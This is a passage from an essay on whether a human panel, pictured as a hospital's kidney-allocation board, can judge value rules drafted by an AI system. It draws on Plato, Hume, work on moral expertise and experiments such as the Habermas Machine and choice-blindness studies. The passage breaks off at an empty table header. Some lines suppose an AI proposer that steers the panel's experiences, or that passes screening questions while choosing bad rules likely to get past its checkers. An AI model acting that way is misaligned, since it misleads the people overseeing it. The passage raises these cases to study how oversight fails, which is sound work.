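Dale and Saad call the standing of debunking arguments extremely controversial. Some critics reject the reasoning behind them because, they say, it would undermine beliefs outside morality as well. When an argument threatens a large part of what someone believes, it may also be more reasonable to doubt the argument than to accept it. The size of the error matters too, since human values might be slightly wrong in ways that a hospital could tolerate, or so badly wrong that any rule the panel liked would be a disaster.

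Street took the argument as a reason to abandon realism. She holds that moral facts depend on the attitudes people actually have, so there is no independent truth that evolution could have led us away from. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette, where nobody worries that our attitudes have led us away from the facts. The drawback is that different attitudes would have produced different moral facts. Lewis thought his own theory did not quite have this consequence, but he admitted that it came "too close for comfort".

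### Extending human ethics to new cases

If moral facts depend on human attitudes, how people extend those attitudes to new cases may matter too. Carlsmith argues for this possibility in a later essay in the same series as his discussion of conceptual research. He describes philosophy partly as a method for deciding how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. People revise their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. When they ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, there may be no single correct way to extend their existing ethics. They may still care that the extension follows their own method, even though they can't say exactly what it is.

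Carlsmith calls the result "human-like" philosophy instead of "correct" philosophy. He suggests that teaching it to AI systems may be less like teaching science, where all rational beings might converge, and more like raising someone in a culture. He leaves open the possibility that some ethics is objectively correct.

Suppose surgeons begin to offer kidneys from genetically modified pigs, and the hospital must decide whether a patient who accepts one keeps her points for a human kidney. The panel's past verdicts don't cover this question. Two proposers could agree with the panel on every familiar pair of patients and still disagree about this case. If the right answer depends on how the panel's members would extend their own ethics, they have some authority that a cleverer outsider lacks. But a very capable AI system could probably predict how they would extend it. Carlsmith expects such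 a system to know how humans would reason and thinks the main difficulty is getting it to reason that way itself. The panel could not easily tell an accurate prediction from a plausible but wrong one.

He does not think the match must be perfect. Two people can have slightly different concepts of honesty and both behave honestly whenever it matters. Many odd cases also matter less because they are odd. A hospital can survive a doubtful decision about pig kidneys and correct it later. He worries more about errors that lead people permanently down the wrong path.

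### When people's reflection diverges

Carlsmith adds that different people might reflect in different ways and reach different conclusions. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, considers the consequences for theories like Lewis's. If something is a value only when all of us would respond to it under ideal conditions, and our responses differ, then perhaps nothing is a value. If instead each person's responses determine that person's own values, people who argue about value are talking past one another. Egan proposes a relativist theory to avoid both results.

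Suppose that, after reflection, half the kidney panel would put years of life first and the other half would put waiting time first. Then no rule would have everyone's idealised endorsement unless both halves would accept the same compromise. Coherent extrapolated volition acts only where people's extrapolated wishes converge, so the hospital might get no instruction from it. To check whether each half would accept a proposed compromise, the panel would have to predict two courses of reflection instead of one.

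People might agree on a procedure even when they disagree about the answer. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that more than 80% of their respondents thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief within ten years. Yet on average, respondents supported settling policy by democracy, expert debate or long thought. The study also asked them to imagine a future society of well-meaning people, better educated than today's professors, whose procedures led to the opposite of the respondent's own view on abortion. On average, respondents still accepted six of the seven procedures, rejecting only reliance on friends and family.

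This mildly supports judging a specification by the process that produced it, but the respondents were not representative of Americans, and people tend to agree with survey statements. A respondent who accepts a hypothetical defeat may also resist a real one. Großmann also objects that appealing to a fair process replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. An evenly divided kidney panel might find it easier to agree on how to vote than on how much a year of waiting should count, but it would still need to decide who votes.

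### When many rules are acceptable

There may instead be several rules that everyone would accept. Spizzirri draws on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy cannot be measured on a common scale. If so, there may be no correct exchange rate between a year of life gained and a year waited. The panel would then have no reason to look for a rate of exactly 1.75. If any rate from one to three would be acceptable, the panel only needs to rule out rates outside that range.

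But Berlin also thought that we can't resolve some conflicts between values without sacrificing something important. Lewis agreed, and held that even God could not pursue some values without betraying others. If they are right, every kidney rule will produce verdicts that the panel regrets, so a single such verdict isn't enough to refute a rule. The panel must distinguish a regrettable verdict that any acceptable rule would also produce from one that shows that this rule is bad.

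The same checker's approvals are more reliable when the set of acceptable rules is large. Suppose the panel approves every acceptable rule and wrongly approves 5% of unacceptable ones. If half the proposals it receives are acceptable, 95% of the rules it approves will be acceptable. That share falls to 69% if one proposal in ten is acceptable, and to 2% if one in a thousand is. These figures assume that the proposer does not choose bad rules that are especially likely to get past the panel.

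## Recognising values one could not have written

Plato raised the panel's difficulty in the *Meno*, which Oklahoma State University's *Unit 3* reprints in English. Socrates and a visitor named Meno are trying to define virtue, and Socrates has found fault with every definition Meno has offered. He admits that he doesn't know what virtue is either. Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how, if they found it, they would know that "this is the thing which you did not know". Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which nobody needs to search for what they already know, and nobody can search for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

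According to a review of the philosopher Gail Fine's *The Possibility of Inquiry* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Fine finds two objections in Meno's questions. One is that a searcher who doesn't know what she is looking for has no target, and the other is that she would not recognise the thing if she found it. If an AI system drafts a kidney rule, the panel doesn't have to search for one, but it still has to be able to recognise a good rule.

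### The boy and the diagonal

Socrates answers by questioning an enslaved boy from Meno's household who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of two feet, which has an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, then works out that this gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries three feet, gets nine, and gives up. Socrates then puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. The tilted square contains half of each original square, so its area is four times two, or eight square feet. The boy counts the pieces and agrees that the diagonal is the side they wanted. Its length is 2√2 feet, about 2.83, which no fraction equals exactly, so he could not have found it by guessing fractions.

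On Fine's reading, Meno wrongly assumes that people who don't know something have no information about it. The boy lacked knowledge but had true beliefs, such as that a square has four equal sides, and these were enough to work with. Similarly, someone who doesn't know where a friend lives but remembers a green door might recognise the house, while someone with no information about it would walk past. The reviewer suspects this answer is too easy, because Meno seems to have known the difference between knowledge and true belief all along.

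One might also object that Socrates gave the boy the answer. In the course notes *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, Haslanger offers the reply that Socrates only supplied options, and the boy judged for himself which were correct. The plan gives the panel the boy's role. Socrates' own explanation is that the soul learned everything before birth and is now remembering it. Haslanger asks how the soul learned it the first time, and suggests that the boy may have reached the answer by reasoning from beliefs he already had.

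But the boy's partial grasp gave him a test, because he knew that the new square had to measure eight square feet and he could count. The panel knows some verdicts that a fair rule must give, but many rules give those verdicts, and it has no test that would single out the fair one. Socrates is in the same position as the panel, since he understands virtue well enough to refute a definition of it but not to confirm one. He can show that Meno's latest definition fails, because it explains virtue in terms of justice, which Meno has already called a part of virtue. After the geometry, they suppose that virtue is a kind of knowledge, but Socrates soon doubts this too, because he would then expect to find people who teach it, and he has not found any.

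### Hume on fine strokes

The 18th-century philosopher David Hume was more hopeful about beauty. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, he wrote that many people have only a faint sense of it when left to themselves, yet are "capable of relishing any fine stroke, which is pointed out to them". He thought good taste spreads this way. A few sharp judges admire a poem, others learn to enjoy it, and each convert wins over more people. If people can learn to recognise good values in the same way, a panel could come to appreciate a good rule that its members would never have thought of.

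Hume also described how a judge can prove a point to people who can't perceive it themselves. In a story he takes from *Don Quixote*, two men taste wine from a barrel. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other finds it good apart from a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume says their taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, but they would have had a harder time convincing anyone.

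In Hume's story, emptying the barrel settles the dispute about the wine, but moral arguments have no such physical test. For disputes in criticism, Hume suggests showing the doubter a principle, illustrating it with examples he already finds convincing, and then showing that it covers the case he missed. A patients' group could try this on the kidney panel. The members may agree that a hospital shouldn't mark patients down for being poor, even though poor people tend to die younger. The group then points out that the rule marks disabled patients down for their shorter life expectancy. A member who accepts the first judgement must accept the second or explain the difference, and either response teaches the panel something about its own values.

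Other parts of the essay are less encouraging. Hume held that practice improves a person's judgement of an art just as it improves her skill at making it. A novice can at most say, hesitantly, that the whole work is beautiful or ugly. If the same is true of rules, a good checker needs experience close to a drafter's, and the panel saves less by leaving the drafting to someone else. Hume also warned that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon palls, so he wanted critics to go over a work more than once. A panel reading fluent machine-written prose needs to do the same.

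Hume observed that writers of every age praise justice and humanity, but that part of this agreement comes from the words, since "virtue" implies praise in any language. The writers differ over particular cases. Homer's Ulysses lies even when he has no need to, while his son, in a French epic by Fénelon, risks his life rather than depart from the truth. Hume concluded that there is very little merit in delivering true general precepts. For the same reason, everyone on the panel would approve a page that told the hospital to allocate kidneys justly and humanely, but their approval would be almost meaningless, because the panel can't tell whether it agrees with a proposer until the page specifies who gets the kidney.

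### Telling who the experts are

The panel might try to judge the specification's author instead of the specification. Hume also needed a way to judge people, because his standard of taste was the joint verdict of true critics. He found it embarrassing to say how anyone could tell these critics from pretenders, and answered that this is a question of fact, which people have to argue about as best they can.

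Ethicists call this difficulty the credentials problem. People must be able to tell good moral advice from bad to pick out a moral expert, but if they can do that, they have little need of one. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) defines experts as people whose testimony others ought to trust, and notes that this trust goes beyond what those others can verify. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but to check a moral adviser's record, evaluators would first have to decide which of her advice was right.

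The philosopher Sarah McGrath makes a similar point in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. She said that taking someone's word on a moral question is in principle no worse than taking a physicist's word about the universe, but that moral experts are especially hard to identify. She distinguishes deference about facts from what she calls pure moral deference. Students who believe a history professor about which Nazi was the worst are trusting his knowledge of what each one did. A man who has all the facts about farming and sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but gives it up because his wife says it's immoral, is trusting her moral judgement. The kidney panel defers about facts when it asks a specialist how many years a transplant will add. It would be engaging in pure moral deference if it accepted an AI system's answer on how much those years should count.

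The Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* reports McGrath's argument that, because nobody has an independent way to identify moral experts, people should treat everyone as their equal on moral matters and give opposing opinions the same weight as their own. Sherman's *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* argues that people who favour marriage equality and gender equality can now reject this view on those two issues. If McGrath is right, a panel that disagrees with its AI proposer has no more reason to trust its own opinion than the AI's.

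The credentials problem is most serious if moral expertise is all or nothing. Cholbi thinks that basic moral knowledge is widespread, and that hardly anyone is unaware of the presumption against deceiving or injuring people. The panel can therefore screen proposers with easy questions, and dismiss one that would favour people who share the surgeon's name. This removes incompetent proposers, but one trying to mislead the panel would answer the easy questions correctly. Cholbi also points out that people turn to moral experts when their own judgements about cases are in dispute, and that they want to learn what to "observe". The panel's verdicts are therefore least useful for testing proposers on the questions where it most wants help.

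### Accepting a rule and understanding it

Even if the wife in McGrath's example is right about meat, her husband won't know whether to eat oysters, because he doesn't know whether she objects to animal suffering, pollution or killing as such. He has accepted a moral claim without understanding it. Someone who understood it could give the reasons and apply them to new cases. A panel that accepted the page of points on trust would likewise not know what to do when the first pig kidney arrived.

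Socrates similarly said that the boy's new opinions were like a dream, and that they would become knowledge if people asked him the same questions often and in different forms. The hospital could question its panel in the same way. Before the vote, each member would explain why the rule counts waiting time and predict its result for ten new pairs, to show that they understood the page they were approving.

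Cholbi uses Aristotle's distinction between "the that" and "the why" of morality, and argues that people who seek moral advice are usually struggling with the why. He considers an adviser who believes that morality can't be reduced to principles and judges every case afresh. Even if she were always right, people wouldn't know how much confidence to have in her, because she couldn't explain her advice by appealing to principles. By the same reasoning, a page of points with reasons attached is easier to check than an AI system that only names the winner of each pair. But a bad rule can also come with good-sounding reasons, and noticing their flaws takes some understanding.

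People can understand a rule they could not have invented, as the boy did when he followed the diagonal Socrates had drawn. But some values take longer than an afternoon to understand. A panel member who suspects that she undervalues waiting time might spend her mornings for a month on a dialysis ward, where patients typically spend about four hours attached to a machine, three times a week. She goes because the nurses seem to see something that she is missing. She may later have a further reason for going, but she can't act on it yet because she doesn't yet appreciate what she hopes to learn. Her partial grasp of the value is enough for her to start learning it.

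The month may also mislead her. If she had spent it with surgeons who took pride in how long their transplants lasted, she might have come back caring more about years of life. Each experience changes the standard she later uses to judge it, so feeling wiser afterwards doesn't show that she made the right choice. A proposer that chose which wards the panel visited would strongly influence what the panel came to value.

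### An anti-slavery code in 1700

Imagine that a visitor from the present shows the people of an English port in 1700 a legal code that forbids owning, buying or selling human beings. Some own slave ships, some sell sugar grown by enslaved people, and some have no connection with the trade. The code is short, and everyone understands what it requires.

Many of them would reject it. McGrath writes, in a passage quoted in Phillips's (2020) review of her book *Moral Knowledge*, that the injustice of slavery seems obvious to many people today but would once have seemed obviously false to countless people who thoroughly understood the claim. She contrasts it with 1 + 1 = 2, which has probably never seemed false to many people who understood it. Some people of the time did reject slavery, however. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned their fellow Quakers against it, appealing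 to the Golden Rule. Living in that period did not prevent people from recognising the better code, so something else must explain why only some did.

A reader who stands to lose money may fail to recognise good values. Hume thought that a critic who can't forget his own interests loses all authority, and McGrath recalls Montaigne's suggestion that people in a quarrel should ask a passing stranger to judge it. A reader's interest also affects how strong his verdict is as evidence. If slave traders approve 10% of good anti-slavery codes and 1% of bad ones, a trader's approval multiplies the odds that a code is good by ten. His rejection barely lowers them, since he rejects 90% of the good codes and 99% of the bad ones.

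But most of the countless people McGrath mentions probably never owned a slave, so money can't be the whole explanation. Another argument in her book suggests why a reader with no financial stake might also go wrong. If you think a kind of behaviour is wrong, and then learn that someone you consider upright regularly does it, you may reasonably become less sure that it is wrong. In a port where the most respected families traded in slaves, a reader could reason this way and grow more confident that the trade was acceptable.

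Excluding everyone with a stake would also remove the people who knew most about slavery. An enslaved reader had a great deal at stake in the code, and could have told the others what the trade was like. Her wish to be free would not by itself show that she rejected slavery for everyone, but the others would have struggled to judge the code properly without hearing from her. The hospital faces the same choice in deciding whether to include dialysis patients on its panel.

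Missing concepts explain less in the case of slavery. Phillips replies to McGrath that the injustice of slavery is not the best example of a self-evident moral claim. He prefers claims like those the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed, such as that an action's causing pain is a reason not to do it, and he thinks it would be harder to argue that these seemed false to countless people until recently. Readers in 1700 also knew the Golden Rule, but many failed to apply it to enslaved Africans or thought that something else outweighed it. People in 1700 did lack the concepts for some other values. A law against sharing people's genetic data, for example, would have meant nothing to them, however honest and disinterested they were.

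Greater reasoning ability would not reliably have solved the problem either, since Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. A clever shipowner can accept the Golden Rule and then find a reason why it doesn't cover the people he transports as cargo. This case alone can't separate the effects of money, social circle and argument, because shipowners mostly associated with people who shared their interests. Comparing ports, families and reading habits might separate them. The case does suggest that a checker can fully understand a better code and hold principles that support it, yet still fail to recognise that it is better.

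### Seeing a wrong and designing what replaces it

One argument for the plan is that social reformers have been better at seeing wrongs than at designing the norms to replace them. If so, people are better at judging values than at writing them, and an AI system could supply the missing designs.

Abolition fits this pattern, because the reformers recognised that slavery was wrong but replaced it with a poor arrangement. When the British Parliament ended slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. It also required most of the freed people to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", unpaid for most of the week, an arrangement that lasted until 1838.

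However, the legislators' judgement was limited. When they approved the written proposal to end slavery, they also approved its worst clauses, the compensation and the apprenticeships. Recognising that slavery was wrong only required finding fault with the old rule, but judging the new one required thinking about wages, land, compensation and the freedom to leave, which is close to the work of writing it.

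The record of reform also overstates how well reformers recognised wrongs, because people remember the reformers they now agree with. Americans who condemned interracial marriage also believed they were seeing a wrong. Measuring how well people recognise wrongs would require counting the campaigns that later generations consider mistaken, and those generations may be mistaken too.

### Nodding along

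Even a checker with no stake, the right concepts and plenty of time may read a page less carefully than she would have written it. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, made this point in a July 2026 post quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. He was explaining why he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy, and why journals should reject AI-written papers. Schwitzgebel considers it risky to let a model write a text and then check that it expresses your own thoughts, because agreeing with a text is very different from producing one. It's easy to accept a word that is only approximately right once it is on the page. Even experts don't know everything that guides their choice of words, so a writer who accepts the model's phrasing may lose something without noticing.

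The phrase "years already waited" shows how this could happen to the kidney panel. The hospital could count from the day a patient started dialysis or from the day a doctor put her on the transplant list. If it counted from the listing date, patients whose doctors refer them late would lose years of credit. Anyone drafting the rule would have to choose a starting date, and would probably think about those patients while choosing. A panel member reading the finished page may think waiting time sounds fair and move on.

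Schwitzgebel's claim rests on his experience of writing, and some of his readers had different experiences. One commented that recent models seem rather good at grasping what people wanted to say but couldn't quite express. This is how the plan is meant to work, and people do sometimes feel that a sentence says what they had meant all along. But the feeling is weak evidence, because someone who has settled for an approximate word may feel the same way. Another commenter, Matthew Braham, had just marked 49 exam answers and found that he had been lenient towards neat handwriting and harsh towards scrawls. Machine-written pages are always neat, so people may be too lenient towards them as well.

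The panel could reduce the risk by doing a little of the drafting before seeing the proposal. Each member would write down what should count as waiting, what should count as a benefit, and which patients she worries about. A rule that counts waiting time from the wrong day would then conflict with her notes. This takes an hour or two instead of the months a full draft might need, but it exposes only the choices that at least one member thought of.

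## Experiments on how people judge value statements

Schwitzgebel and the readers who disagreed with him were generalising from their own experience of machine-written text. Experiments provide firmer evidence, although none of those below exactly matches the kidney panel's task. People's judgements are consistent enough to be useful when they choose between statements, rank answers or say which of two values is wiser. Those judgements look less reliable when researchers secretly reverse people's answers or ask the same moral question again a few days later.

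### Statements written for a divided group

The largest of these experiments, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), tested an AI system that writes statements for groups who disagree. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. About five people receive a question, such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16, and each has five minutes to write a private paragraph giving an opinion and reasons. One language model drafts many candidate group statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election to choose which ones to show. The members rank the statements shown and privately criticise the winner, and the system then revises it.

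To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to act as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement that the group liked best. The other members preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also agreed more strongly with the system's statements, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length (126 words against 105).

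So people can recognise a statement as better than one written by a mediator from their own group who had training and a bonus. The difference was modest, since the mediators' statements still won 44% of comparisons. The mediators were also amateurs who could not revise their statements after criticism, and a professional might have beaten the system.

Participants also compared the group's final statement, which the machine wrote, with the paragraphs they had written themselves. They said that the statement best expressed their current view in 66.6% of rounds, and they chose their own paragraph in 33.3%. They reported no change in their view in 60.3% of rounds. So in at least 27% of rounds, a participant reported an unchanged view but thought the machine's statement expressed it better than their own paragraph. The plan's defenders hope for this result. But participants had only five minutes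 to write their paragraphs, and people may not notice when their views have changed.

The clearest result comes from the criticism stage. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. To test whether they liked it only because they saw it last and had put work into it, Tessler and colleagues ran another 50 groups. Everyone wrote criticisms and then ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the criticisms. Members ranked the statements that took account of their criticisms higher. People could therefore identify what was wrong with a statement they had not written, and their criticisms improved the next draft. The kidney panel could also ask its members for criticisms, which would give it more information than a Last Judge who can only answer 1 or 0.

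Criticism also helped members who were outnumbered. Tessler and colleagues measured how close each statement was to the views of each side in divided groups. The minority's opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, the same as the minority's average share of the group, and 36% in the statements revised after criticism.

People's opinions changed while they judged the statements. In the first set of groups, the share that unanimously supported one side rose from 22.8% before discussion to 38.6% after. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, so a government would have found majority support only by asking after the discussion. The researchers found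 no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts. If a panel's opinions change while it checks a kidney rule, somebody still has to decide whether to judge the rule by its earlier or later opinions.

There is little other evidence of this kind. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that there has been much speculation about using language models in deliberation but relatively little empirical work on how well the models perform.

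### Why a preferred statement may still be wrong

Tessler and colleagues trained their system to write statements that a group would endorse, and then measured how much the group endorsed them. Five people are the best judges of whether they agree with a text, but a rule for allocating kidneys also has to be right about patients outside the group.

Winning broad endorsement can conflict with deciding specific cases, because a divided panel can more easily endorse a vague page than one that specifies who gets a donated kidney. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a group statement because it fairly reports a remaining disagreement. This is a strength in a summary of a debate, but a rule has to settle the disagreement.

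*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives real examples of statements that win approval because they have very little content. In an earlier project at Anthropic, members of the public voted on one another's proposed principles for an AI system. The principles that emerged as shared values included that the AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing, which nobody would vote against.

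People may also prefer a statement for its style. Tessler and colleagues asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements that the groups had received. The outsiders found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but found no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions, whether they included the minority's view or how polarising they were.

The system also has no way to check facts. If the members wrongly believe that transplants rarely help anyone over 60, the statement may repeat the mistake, and the members will recognise it as their own opinion. A stricter experiment would show a group what each statement implies for cases the group has not discussed, and count how many of those verdicts the members accept. If they accepted 90% of the verdicts from their favourite statement and 90% from the runner-up, their preference would have had little to do with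 the statements' content.

### Judging which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted the public to express values more specific than slogans, so they designed a process in which people state a value and then judge other people's. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, who asks what she should do; a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework; and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

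An interviewer built on GPT-4 then asked the participant what a chatbot should consider when it answers. It turned the replies into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. A card might include looking for people in the girl's life who have more wisdom and experience.

According to Klingefjord and colleagues, people who are asked about their values usually talk about goals, rules or slogans, such as "Abortion is murder". After GPT-4 interviewed them, 97% of participants arrived at a card describing a value. They overwhelmingly agreed that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and those who had begun with an ideological slogan agreed as much as the rest. So participants, who rarely produced a usable statement alone, accepted ones that GPT-4 had written from their answers. But because GPT-4 also asked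 the questions, it is hard to tell how much of each card came from the participant. If GPT-4 had nudged a participant towards a slightly different value, she might have accepted that card too.

In the next stage, each participant read three short stories about an imaginary person who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Participants agreed, for example, that it was wiser to help people put their own understanding into words than to hand them a bulleted list of viewpoints. Wherever a majority answered yes, the researchers drew an arrow from one value to the other. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The whole process took each participant about 15 minutes. Most participants (89%) thought their own value was in a fair position in the graph, including people whose value others had judged less wise than a neighbouring one.

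The graph contained only one small contradiction, a set of arrows that ran in a circle, as if A were wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that people can assess claimed gains in wisdom that they have not experienced themselves. They hope that a superintelligent AI system could one day draft new values and arrows for people to check and approve.

However, GPT-4 wrote every story, and the researchers instructed it to make the move from one value to the other look like a plausible gain in wisdom. If it wrote stories only in the direction it found convincing, a participant who answered yes to everything would also produce a graph with almost no circles. To find out whether people can recognise the wiser value, the researchers would have to show half of them an equally persuasive story about someone moving the other way. If both stories won a majority,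 the votes would reflect the quality of the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people.

The researchers also showed participants a mixture of cards, some that people had written for the chosen question and some for the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for their own question and 38.3% of the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations, and it may be. But the rates could also match because the cards were vague enough to suit questions as different as abortion, a child's homework and a riot, or because participants could not tell which cards were relevant.

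The study offers some evidence that a crowd can recognise what people with experience know. In the 60 conversations where a woman said that she had had or considered an abortion, the value named most often, in 22% of them, was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants voted, it rose to the top of a ranking made with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, in which a vote from a highly ranked value counts for more. When the researchers simply counted votes, it slipped slightly. Whether the public seemed to recognise this value therefore depended on how the researchers combined the votes. The evidence also covers only one value on one question, and people who have faced a decision haven't necessarily judged it well.

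### Ranking answers without reading the rule

A developer can also show people how an AI system behaves and ask whether they like it, instead of showing them the specification. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an exercise of this kind with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave.

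OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with people's. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, it agreed with people about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The ranker might have agreed with the participants quite often even without the Model Spec, because it had earlier learned from data about human preferences. OpenAI says that this probably influenced how it read the rules. The agreement therefore doesn't establish that the public largely approves of the Model Spec. To find out how much of the agreement came from the Model Spec, OpenAI could run the same model without it, or with a few rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80%, the exercise would have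 shown mainly that GPT-5 Thinking is good at guessing what people like.

OpenAI also used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new rules and kept those that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted rules by hand. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs that someone was suicidal, a point the automatic method missed. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest.

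Participants judged individual answers, and a machine or a researcher turned those judgements into rules that the participants never saw. OpenAI lists this as a limitation and says that finding out whether a rule matched what people meant would require going back to ask them about the rule and its effects. The step the plan depends on, in which people check the rules, is therefore missing.

Participants also judged each prompt in isolation. OpenAI notes that they did not have to weigh one principle against another, such as freedom to write erotica against children's safety. A member of the public might like each of twenty permissive answers but dislike the rule that produces them after thinking about who else it would apply to.

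### Defending the opposite answer

Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can miss a change much larger than a slight misphrasing. Psychologists ask people to make a choice, secretly swap it for another, and see whether they notice. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, surveyed the moral opinions of 160 people walking through a park. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated topical issues from the Swedish news. One statement was that governments ought to forbid large-scale surveillance of email as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. The experimenter then asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain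 them.

The survey was on a clipboard, and some of the statements on its first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off, uncovering altered versions of those statements. Her ratings stayed where she had written them, but two of the three statements she then read aloud had the opposite meaning. If she had strongly agreed that governments ought to forbid surveillance, the form now showed that she strongly agreed they ought to permit it.

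After removing neutral answers and failed tricks, Hall and colleagues had 271 reversed answers. Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of participants' explanations. Counting only unanimous ratings, 53% of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their own stated view.

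Indifference alone does not explain the missed reversals, which moved answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their answer was more extreme, but they still missed about a third of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest. Politically active people did better on the topical issues, which suggests that having thought about a question before helps.

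The experimenters tried to make it easy to object. They set no time limit, said they had no political agenda, and repeated each answer back in the form "so you do agree that...?" before asking for reasons. To correct a statement, a participant only had to say she had misread it, as those who noticed usually did.

Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that most attitudes are unreal, because it would mean that half the Swedish population had no opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They suggest that the results may partly reflect openness to change, which is not always a fault, since someone who sees both sides of a complicated conflict can argue for either.

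Unlike the kidney panel, the people in the park were not asked whether a new statement was good. They saw their own handwriting beside it, concluded that they had already accepted it, and gave reasons for it. A panel is most likely to do the same with a rule that it has supposedly already approved. If a proposer revises clause 4 after the vote and the minutes record that everyone supported clause 4, members may defend the new version without noticing the change. A careful hospital would have someone compare the two texts word for word.

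In the test of understanding suggested earlier, panel members explain the rule and predict its results. The experiment also weakens the explanation part of that test. The people in the park could find reasons for the opposite of what they thought, so a correct prediction is better evidence of understanding than a good explanation.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to AI-written text. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of responses from an AI system and chose the better one, a task AI companies pay people to do. On four trials per person, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

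In one trial, a participant chose a response that referred to the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the rejected response, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate.

Some participants who missed the swaps still seemed to remember something, because their justifications described the response they had actually chosen. Others reported none of the swaps at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this makes no difference for a company collecting judgements, since the company records only the answer the person lets stand.

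Wu's study is not a replication of the moral survey, and several things may have made the swaps hard to spot. The participants had no personal stake in the texts and could not see the two responses side by side when they gave their reasons. They agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time, against 50% by chance, so many of the pairs were probably close, and people with only a slight preference have little to notice when their choice is swapped. The study is also small and has a single author. Still, reading a machine-written specification would resemble both experiments, since it would describe the readers' own values but in someone else's words.

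### The same two patients, ten times over

A checker who accepts a reversed answer might still answer consistently if nobody interferes. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this on the kidney panel's problem by showing people pairs of fictional patients and asking which one should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

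The larger of their two studies described each patient by the years of life the transplant would add, the number of elderly dependants, the years already waited, the hours per week the patient could work afterwards, and weight. The researchers chose three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. The table shows one easy pair and two controversial ones. Stability is the share of a participant's answers to a repeated pair that went to the patient she chose more often, so it is at least 50%.

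| Patient A | Patient B | Share choosing A | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
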